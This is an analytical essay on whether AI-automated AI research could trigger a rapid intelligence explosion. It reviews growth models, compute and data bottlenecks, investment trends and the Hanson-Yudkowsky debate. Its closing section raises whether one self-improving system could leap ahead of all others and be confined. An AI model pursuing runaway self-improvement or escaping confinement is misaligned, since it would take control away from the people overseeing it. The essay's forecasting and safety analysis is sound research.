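- the computing power needed to reach a fixed score at classifying images, which halves every nine months;
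- a reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023, which finds only a 2.6-fold gain in those eleven years once it leaves out improvements whose benefit depends on the scale of training.

Tadepalli gives half the weight to the cost of running models, because that cost determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support, and a sixth to each of the other three measures. Using only the first of the four measures would give an r of about 1.4, and using only the last would give about 0.1. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old designs with and without particular innovations, and attributed most of the total gain to changes that help more as training runs get bigger. This weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion, because those changes may stop producing gains if the stock of chips stops growing.

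Even if ideas get much harder to find, r can stay above 1, which would allow progress to accelerate. Computer chips are an example. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that research on chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times over the period, and research effort had to double only a little more than four times to keep this up. That makes r about 5.

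### How long each round takes

When r is above 1, the growth equation has the odd consequence that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the example with r = 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that they all fit into 29 months. On a graph, efficiency climbs towards a vertical line at month 29, called a vertical asymptote.

Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that he is not sure anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. A model can describe growth well for a while and then fail, as an exponential model does for bacteria in a dish once they run out of food. Ord finds that for growth even to head towards an asymptote, more would have to be true than the economists' equation suggests.

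The choice of formula is part of the problem. In the standard equation, the pace of progress is proportional to some power of A. A power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth and any higher power gives an asymptote, so no power gives growth between the two. But if the pace is proportional to A · log A, growth overtakes every exponential while staying finite at every date. This could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Only a narrow family of formulas behaves this way, though, and Ord would treat the possibility as little more than a footnote if this were the equation's only problem.

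The equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas developers have to finish one improvement before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time one round of improvement takes the "generation time". If each round takes three months, only eight fit into two years. Each round adds a finite amount, so efficiency can't become infinite, however large the gains are.

Ord proves that an asymptote occurs if and only if capability grows without limit and the generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. How much each round adds hardly matters. If the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, the gains are astronomical, but the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, is infinite, so there is no asymptote. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and adding just 1/n to A each round is enough to produce an asymptote.

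In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that would meet both conditions. AI would do the research that doubles computer speeds, then run on the faster computers. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero in practice. An AI system can redesign its surrounding software in seconds, but such changes account for only a tiny part of AI progress. Developing a better way to train a model from scratch takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades.

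The delay before gains feed back into research makes a large difference over two years as well as in the long run. With r = 1.5 and a first doubling of six months, efficiency grows 190-fold in two years if gains feed back continuously. If they feed back only at the end of each round, it grows about 58-fold with three-month rounds and about 39-fold with six-month rounds. By month 30, the continuous version has already passed its asymptote, while the version with three-month rounds has reached about 440-fold. Feeding gains back in rounds therefore removes the asymptote and much of the two-year gain, but growth is still well above the 16-fold of a steady exponential.

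Ord considers it quite plausible that progress would go through three phases. First, AI would take over more of the research and shorten each round, so the growth rate would climb. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would become exponential, at a much faster rate than when people did the research. Eventually capability would approach a ceiling and level off. That ceiling might be far below the limits of intelligence itself, for example because training data runs out of useful information or because neural networks are a poor design compared with what is possible.

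Ord's analysis also weakens every estimate in the table of r. Those estimates cover only progress so far, whereas an explosion depends on how returns behave over the whole course of progress. Without a strong assumption about the formula, measurements over a limited range cannot confirm an explosion or rule one out, and Ord accepts them only as limited evidence. Even monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would not show that an asymptote was coming, because if the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but finite at every date.

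(Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. It crosses 1 at the same point as λ/β, but the values otherwise differ. With λ = 1, an r of 1.5 becomes 1.33 in Ord's notation.)

People who expect a sudden takeoff can accept nearly all of this, because their forecast doesn't depend on progress becoming infinite. Ord agrees that the danger doesn't either. If AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress, even if the curve otherwise kept its shape. Ord also points out that the economists' equation covers only efficiency, so it describes a "labour explosion", with ever more copies of an equally intelligent researcher. AI could work on its intelligence at the same time, so Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound.

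### More researchers or better ones

A huge increase in the number of AI researchers helps only if numbers can make up for ability. In the growth equation, a large enough number always can. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore divides AI progress into two parts. Efficiency is how much research output a unit of computing power yields on the tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The model treats tasks as complements, so plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires both

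λη/β > 1 (efficiency) and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1 (capability).

Here η (eta) measures how quickly efficiency rises as AI technology advances, and μ (mu) measures how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can substitute for another, from 0 (not at all) up to but not including 1. The efficiency condition is the familiar r > 1, applied to the cost of running AI.

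Growth fades if either the efficiency condition or the capability condition holds without the other. With efficiency alone, AI needs very little compute for the tasks it can do, but research has to wait for people to do the rest. With capability alone, AI can do almost everything, but the chips never run more AI researchers than before, and those researchers have to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07, the figure in the table above. The capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the task length at which models succeed half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software. The estimate also depends on how working time divides between short and long tasks. In METR's task set,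 that division suggests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, which is above 1, though the 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below 1.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

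Tadepalli points out that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. It is also not the probability of a sudden takeoff, because it includes cases only just above the threshold, which would look much like ordinary exponential growth for years. The model is also continuous, so its explosions end in an asymptote that Ord's argument about generation times would rule out.

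The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the combinations. Learning how fast it is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Benchmark scores are a limited guide here because they mostly measure what models can do, not how efficiently they do it.

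The capability estimate also has weaknesses. The 60% figure rests on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If the calculation includes tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. If we also assume that no task can substitute for another, they fall to about 0.5 and the condition fails. METR's tasks are also well specified, so a longer time horizon may not mean that AI is much better at choosing research directions.

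Other simplifications could make an explosion look less likely than it is. Tadepalli's model always leaves some tasks for people, so it can't represent the complete automation that the AI Futures Project expects. It would also treat an AI system with better research judgement than any human as only a more efficient worker on that task. Tadepalli acknowledges both limits, and also that the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

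### How strong the loop is today

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam is much more pessimistic about self-improvement. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimated in September that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but no sudden jump to superintelligence soon.

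Naam's figure uses a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which represents AI development as a network in which, for example, better AI models help researchers find better algorithms, which make the next AI models better. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities around it. If a loop has two links with elasticities of 0.5 and 0.4, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.2% improvement after one trip around the loop. In *RSI Simulator*, a web game that the investment firm Paradigm based on the paper's model, the critical number is the effect of current AI capabilities on the rate of discovery. If the loop sustains itself when this number reaches 1, as in the simpler equations, Naam's estimate means a 1% better AI model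 now speeds up discovery by only 0.1% to 0.2%.

Cunningham and colleagues also find, using a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the feedback is not currently strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although it appears to be strengthening.

A loop that is five to ten times too weak seems to contradict an r of 1.07 or 1.2. But r describes a future in which AI does all the research, while the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues describes feedback as it is now, with people still doing much of the work. The growth equation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that AI supplies 15% of effective research effort and people supply the rest. If software becomes 1% more efficient, total research effort then rises by only 0.15%. In general, growth accelerates only when

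r × (AI's share of research effort) > 1.

With r = 1.07 and AI supplying 15% of the effort, the product is 0.16, about a sixth of the 1 needed for the loop to sustain itself. This is not Naam's own calculation, and the 15% is made up, but it shows that a loop can be as weak as Naam estimates even when r is above 1. The loop would begin to sustain itself when AI supplied two thirds of the effort at r = 1.5, or 93% at r = 1.07, but no share would be enough if r were below 1.

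Naam asks whether AI self-improvement would keep accelerating even if the loop were fully autonomous. Answering that from the strength of today's loop would also require an estimate of how much stronger the loop would become as AI took over the remaining work.

The measures of progress are not interchangeable either. Forethought's A is software efficiency, while Ord's can be any measure of cognitive capability. Ord warns that some measures could reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, a model that never failed on METR's kind of task would have an infinite time horizon but might still lack creativity. Tadepalli needs two measures because neither is enough alone. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research benchmarks, from "broad" ones that matter across the economy. Paradigm suggests that narrow capabilities might explode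 first, or that self-improvement might accelerate in spurts and then stall. An explosion on one measure therefore need not be an explosion on the others, and people would become obsolete only if broad capabilities improved too.

Two of the nine economists behind the model have cautioned against relying on its numbers. In a July note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least sure how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve, the link that Paradigm also identifies as critical. They discuss several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including a lack of data or experiments, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that they cannot rule out an "extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

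Naam acknowledges that the estimate could be wrong and asks for better data. The essay also argues that there are no signs of acceleration, but less than six weeks later METR published its estimate for Anthropic. A doubling of the pace is a sign of acceleration, though not proof of a runaway loop.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, finds many of the sceptics' points "quite interesting and compelling" but still expects superintelligence by 2030. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about the explosion and thinks that AI in 2040 will look godlike with or without one. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published in November, Smith (2026) went further and doubted that this was the right debate for people worried about AI safety. That may be reasonable for someone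 thinking about 2040. The question does matter for a forecast about 2028, because two years, unlike fourteen, is too short for a modest rate of growth to add up.

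## How far computing power, experiments and money limit the speed

If AI comes to do AI research, thinking will be the easiest part of the work to supply. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many AI researchers one company could run on today's chips. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), and a model uses about half a million of them on a research task that takes a person eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

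Those 20 million would still have to test their ideas. Nobody can reliably tell by thought alone whether a change will improve a language model, so researchers compare a model trained with the change to one trained without it. These experiments need chips, and a chip running an experiment can't run an AI researcher at the same time. The third premise, that scarce inputs don't slow self-improvement much, therefore depends largely on how far better thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

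The need for computing power already limits how much AI can speed up its own development. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic's Mythos model made the company's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Because progress also depends on computing power, Todd expected this to make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

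### Substitutes and complements

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Here the inputs are research labour and computing power, whereas Tadepalli's σ compared research tasks with each other. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power, σ is the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per researcher. At σ = 2 that ratio rises by 2%, because chips can easily replace people. At σ = 0 it doesn't change, just as a taxi firm that needs exactly one driver per car keeps that ratio whatever drivers are paid.

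Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Below 1, they are complements. More labour then helps less and less, and the pace of research approaches a ceiling that no amount of labour can lift. If labour and chips matter equally today and the stock of chips stays fixed, the standard formula is

pace = (½ + ½ · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where L is research labour as a multiple of today's. When σ is below 1, the term with L shrinks to nothing as L grows, which leaves a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

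| σ | Pace with 1,000 times today's labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no ceiling |

Tom Davidson applies this formula to AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates for other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Epoch AI had used an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon end.

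A ceiling does not by itself rule out a sudden takeoff. At σ = 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labour still produces ten years of progress in one year. At σ = 0.5, two years could never produce more than four years of progress, however much labour is added. The table also leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find. Near the ceiling, extra labour can no longer make up for this, so progress slows.

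Davidson thinks σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. The industrial estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. And AI researchers can run smaller experiments or stop hopeless ones early, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. These differences are good reasons to distrust the industrial estimates, but they don't provide a better one. Davidson himself gives only a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

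Even when σ = 1 and there is no ceiling, a takeoff is hard to achieve, because only labour's share of the returns to research counts towards the feedback. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill find that if computing power supplies two thirds of research effort, the effective returns fall about threefold, to below 1.

### What four laboratories did with their money

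Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI research itself. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated staff numbers, pay, the rental price of chips and the computing power used for research. If the companies bought much more computing power per employee when chips got cheaper relative to staff, computing power and staff are probably substitutes.

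Whitfill and Wu ran the calculation in two ways. When they counted raw computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests that labour and chips are strong substitutes. As chips became far cheaper relative to staff, the companies bought far more of them per employee.

They then counted experiments close to the size of each company's largest models. These models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips got cheaper. But the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as they would if they could not do without the experiments. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

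The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over time. In that case the number of large experiments changed too, but the second calculation assumes that it stayed constant. That calculation also has training computing on both sides of the equation, so its very close fit to the data is weak evidence that it is right. The first calculation's result of 2.58 is also uncertain, because a different way of pricing chips lowers it to 0.89. That is just low enough to count as complements, though it implies a ceiling of about 300 times today's pace.

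Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, call the evidence on computing power mixed. They conclude from limited data that a software intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they consider it unclear whether experiments have to. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, because outsiders can't answer the question without those figures.

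### Whether small experiments are enough

More efficient software reduces the computing power needed to run both experiments and AI researchers, so neither input is fixed. When an algorithm needs half the computing power, a company can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. The objection is that the largest models grow too, so the number of experiments near their size does not increase. Davidson, writing for Forethought, replies that the number of such experiments anyone could run has already fallen, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it has not.

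A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the history of individual algorithmic discoveries in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and found that the largest advances had needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that many innovations help mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping altogether once there is too little computing power to use them.

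But developers may have found algorithms that work at large scale because they were scaling up and had no reason to look for others. Cunningham and colleagues point out that university laboratories, which have few chips, already look for methods that suit small training runs. An AI system with a fixed stock of chips might do the same. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the evidence for this kind of bottleneck as suggestive but "shaky".

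Good judgement can also save experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours. The baseline was the best attempt at each task by 24 human experts working under the same limits. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this figure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

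Doubling the figure is equivalent to using a chip that runs twice as fast, so this is direct evidence that thought can replace some computing power. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The models now reach a good result much sooner than they used to, but their final scores, measured against the experts' without regard to computing time, have not accelerated. Those scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. Every experiment also ran on one chip, so the test can't show whether its lessons would hold for the largest models, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ.

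### Training runs and other work that takes time

Training a leading model takes about three months. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), Davidson estimates that this would delay an intelligence explosion only slightly if developers shorten their training runs along the way. Davidson's central guess is that software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. To halve training time as well, developers must use one further doubling to train faster instead of training a better model. That makes six doublings instead of five, a delay of about 20%.

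If AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs are still long, the delay is much longer. Davidson simulated this for a company whose software was already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table gives the number of months until efficiency becomes infinite in the simulation. In reality, efficiency would reach some other limit instead.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
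|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining doubles or triples the time, but only one of the nine results is longer than two years. So on these assumptions, retraining would rule out a takeoff within a few months more often than one within two years. Developers can also keep improving an existing model without starting again. But the calculation assumes that they can always shorten a training run by spreading it over more chips. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as retraining would delay progress.

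Some work, such as training, has to happen in sequence. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can begin the next round. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, allow more of this work to happen at once.

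Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual models of an intelligence explosion still hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion happens later. If they improve more slowly than both, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. Nobody has measured how fast the tools improve, but Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

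### Tasks that stay with people

The tasks that AI can't do limit the overall gain. This limit is less strict than Amdahl's law implies if doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, 90% automation and unlimited AI labour would multiply research capacity by about 370, compared with ten under Amdahl's law. With 50% automation, the limit is about six times instead of two. A company with a fixed stock of chips would gain less because its AI labour is limited.

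AI could also run out of things it can improve. In *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare research to picking apples. Each generation of AI quickly and cheaply picks the apples up to a certain height, and people have to pick the rest until a more capable model arrives. METR found this pattern when it asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but spending beyond the low thousands of dollars per run brought little more. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns fell much less as spending increased.

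On this account, each new model brings a jump and then a pause. The jumps could still add up to a sudden takeoff if each generation improved enough to build the next. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that an explosion is possible despite such bottlenecks if the automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

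### Data and complexity

AI also needs data to learn from. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, according to Chan and colleagues, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Reinforcement learning gets around this in programming and mathematics. It also suits AI research fairly well, because an AI agent can try a change and see whether it helped, but it suits biology less because laboratory feedback is slow and expensive. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* concludes that the need for ever better data would slow an explosion but not stop it. A shortage of data could therefore leave AI superhuman at improving AI but much less capable at other work.

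The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that growing complexity will do more to slow progress. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in March 2026, Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. Lambert borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes.

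Lambert gives three reasons. First, AI agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together in one system. More than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. Second, large numbers of agents are hard to use well. A researcher can direct three or four, and some people can direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Third, companies have to decide who gets the chips, and Lambert doubts that they would hand billions of dollars' worth to AI systems working alone. Lambert considers this last obstacle minor.

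The growth equation already includes part of this argument as β, so adding the complexity brake to a low r would count the same difficulty twice. The limit of 300 tasks a day applies to a human supervisor. It would disappear if AI learned to choose the tasks, though Lambert expects AI supervisors to run into the same problem. The point about combining many ideas is stronger, because tests like TasteVal set one task with one score. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace, which is hard to reconcile with linear progress. However, Lambert predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step and warned that the bottom of every S-shaped curve looks exponential.

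### How strong the loop would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues bring these limits together in the model behind Naam's estimate. Research effort here combines the work of people, AI researchers and experiments, and a shortage of staff, chips or data can weaken the loop. With staff and chips fixed, it sustains itself if

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1.

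Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes the third factor 6.5. For the loop to sustain itself, the middle factor then has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

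Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of a model from February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which is 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated. If the gain was instead 1.6-fold, the figure Todd cites, it is only 3% per point, a fifth of what the loop needs.

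The result depends on several strong assumptions. One is that better algorithms are equally useful at every scale, which Gundlach's findings contradict. Another is that companies divide their money efficiently between staff and chips. Research effort has also probably been growing faster than the calculation allows. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. The return to research may therefore be below 1, which would raise the threshold above 15%. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful to researchers, so the latest models may do better. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

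### Chips, electricity and money

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips, but the stock grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This growth relaxes every limit on experiments, and it can reinforce itself, because more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

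Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of as much as $740 billion in 2026, 1.8 times the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) reported plans of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* reported in the same month that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they now spend more than their businesses bring in.

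Even if spending grows 1.8-fold a year, that may not be enough to sustain the current 3.3-fold annual growth in computing power. The price of computing power has historically fallen by about 30% a year, so 1.8 times the money buys only about 2.6 times the computing power. Companies have probably made up the difference by shifting money from other equipment to AI chips, which can't go on forever. Without that shift, spending would have to grow 2.3-fold a year, to $1.7 trillion in 2027 and $3.9 trillion in 2028, more than a tenth of the American economy. Prices may not keep falling either. Todd found that the rental price of chips had risen by 30% in four months, the first sharp increase, and argues that it could go much higher if AI could do the work of well-paid staff. Higher prices would make experiments more expensive but would also attract investment in new data centres.

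Factories, data centres and power supplies take years to build, so a discovery made by AI in 2027 could add few chips before the end of 2028. Local opposition adds to the delay. In the United States, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 and, over three years, of projects worth $85 billion, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But $85 billion is little more than a tenth of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone, so cancellations on this scale would slow growth but not stop it.

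Funding could run short sooner. AI laboratories fund most of their spending with investors' money, not revenue, so their budgets depend on what investors expect AI to do. If those expectations fell before AI had automated research, progress would slow. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms have therefore supplied a little over 40% of the growth in effective training compute, which combines the two. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would fall to a little over 40% of its present pace.

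Algorithmic progress would then slow as well, because researchers would have no extra chips for experiments. Greenblatt uses a formula in which labour accounts for 55% of research effort. With that formula and a return to research of 1, algorithmic progress would eventually fall to 55% of its old rate, even if staff numbers kept tripling every year. Overall progress would be less than a quarter as fast as now. This calculation is rough, but it shows how much a two-year forecast relies on continued investment. The effect before the end of 2028 would probably be smaller, since companies have already ordered many of the chips they will use by then.

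A slowdown would hold back progress less if it came after AI had automated research. Better software alone could keep increasing the number of automated researchers, and progress would depend on how well their work could replace the experiments that the company could no longer afford.

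## Whether one system would leap ahead of all others, and whether it could be confined

The fourth premise is that one system gets far ahead of all the others while the rest of the world is still much the same. This might not happen, because AI research could speed up in many places at once. If a dozen companies automated their laboratories within the same few months, AI would improve quickly, but none of them would control a system far more powerful than the others had.

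The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one small AI project could outgrow everyone else put together, first in late 2008 on a blog they shared and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.) They agreed that machines would one day do much more of the world's thinking, and Hanson accepted that the world economy might then grow much faster.

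### A brain in a basement

Yudkowsky pictured a small team building "a brain in a box in a basement", an AI that can reprogram itself, by combining published research with a few deep insights of its own. In 2011 he guessed that about ten major insights into intelligence were still missing. If so few ideas separate ordinary AI from superintelligence, one team could find the last of them before anyone else.

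Hanson thinks that innovations are usually many, small and shared. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thinks this happened because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which build up across a large community of makers and users.

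He thinks the same is true of minds. A planner could create a desert city with a better design than New York's, but few people would move there, because most of a city's value lies in what it already contains. An AI with a brilliant design but little knowledge would likewise start far behind a world full of knowledgeable people.

Hanson also looked at the arrival of humans, farming and industry, the three events he thinks sped up growth most. Humans displaced their rivals almost completely. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking land, and half from their neighbours copying them. Industry gave northern Europe a large advantage, but no single town took over the world. The first movers' advantage shrank each time, which Hanson attributes mainly to information leaking more easily. Three events are little evidence of a trend, and Hanson himself calls this evidence weak.

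### The step from chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence for a leap comes from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated five to seven million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built much complex new brain machinery. The two species have almost the same brain areas, though some are larger in humans. Yet only humans do science and build nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky concludes that a modest change to a mind's design can make it general enough to solve problems its ancestors never met.

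*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to a species that took over the planet. Developers who keep enlarging their models might similarly get an ordinary improvement most times and an enormous one once. The essay also matches the 500 million years since the Cambrian period to the 70 or so years since AI research began, which makes the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans equivalent to about one year. It describes this comparison as forced.

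Hanson attributes the step to culture. Language let humans pass on what they learned, and culture brings little benefit until there is enough of it to build on. If he is right, language models started past that threshold because they learned from text people had written, so they may already have had this particular gain.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who argued for gradual change in a 2018 post, instead says that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left easy improvements unused. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department, then sees sales jump from almost nothing to millions once it does. AI companies already know that general ability is valuable, so they should find the easy improvements early. Yudkowsky replies that evolution didn't select humans for building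 reactors either, yet they became able to build them.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's answer, but its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. That seems about right, because the evolutionary step makes it plausible that a small change in design can have a large effect, but doesn't show whether AI developers still have such a change ahead of them or whether only one of them would find it.

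### The missing piece and the slightly worse version

Some inventions do nothing useful until the last part is in place. Yudkowsky's examples include the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which was not a bigger version of an aeroplane that flew badly. AI might work the same way if only one missing insight separates useful software from true intelligence.

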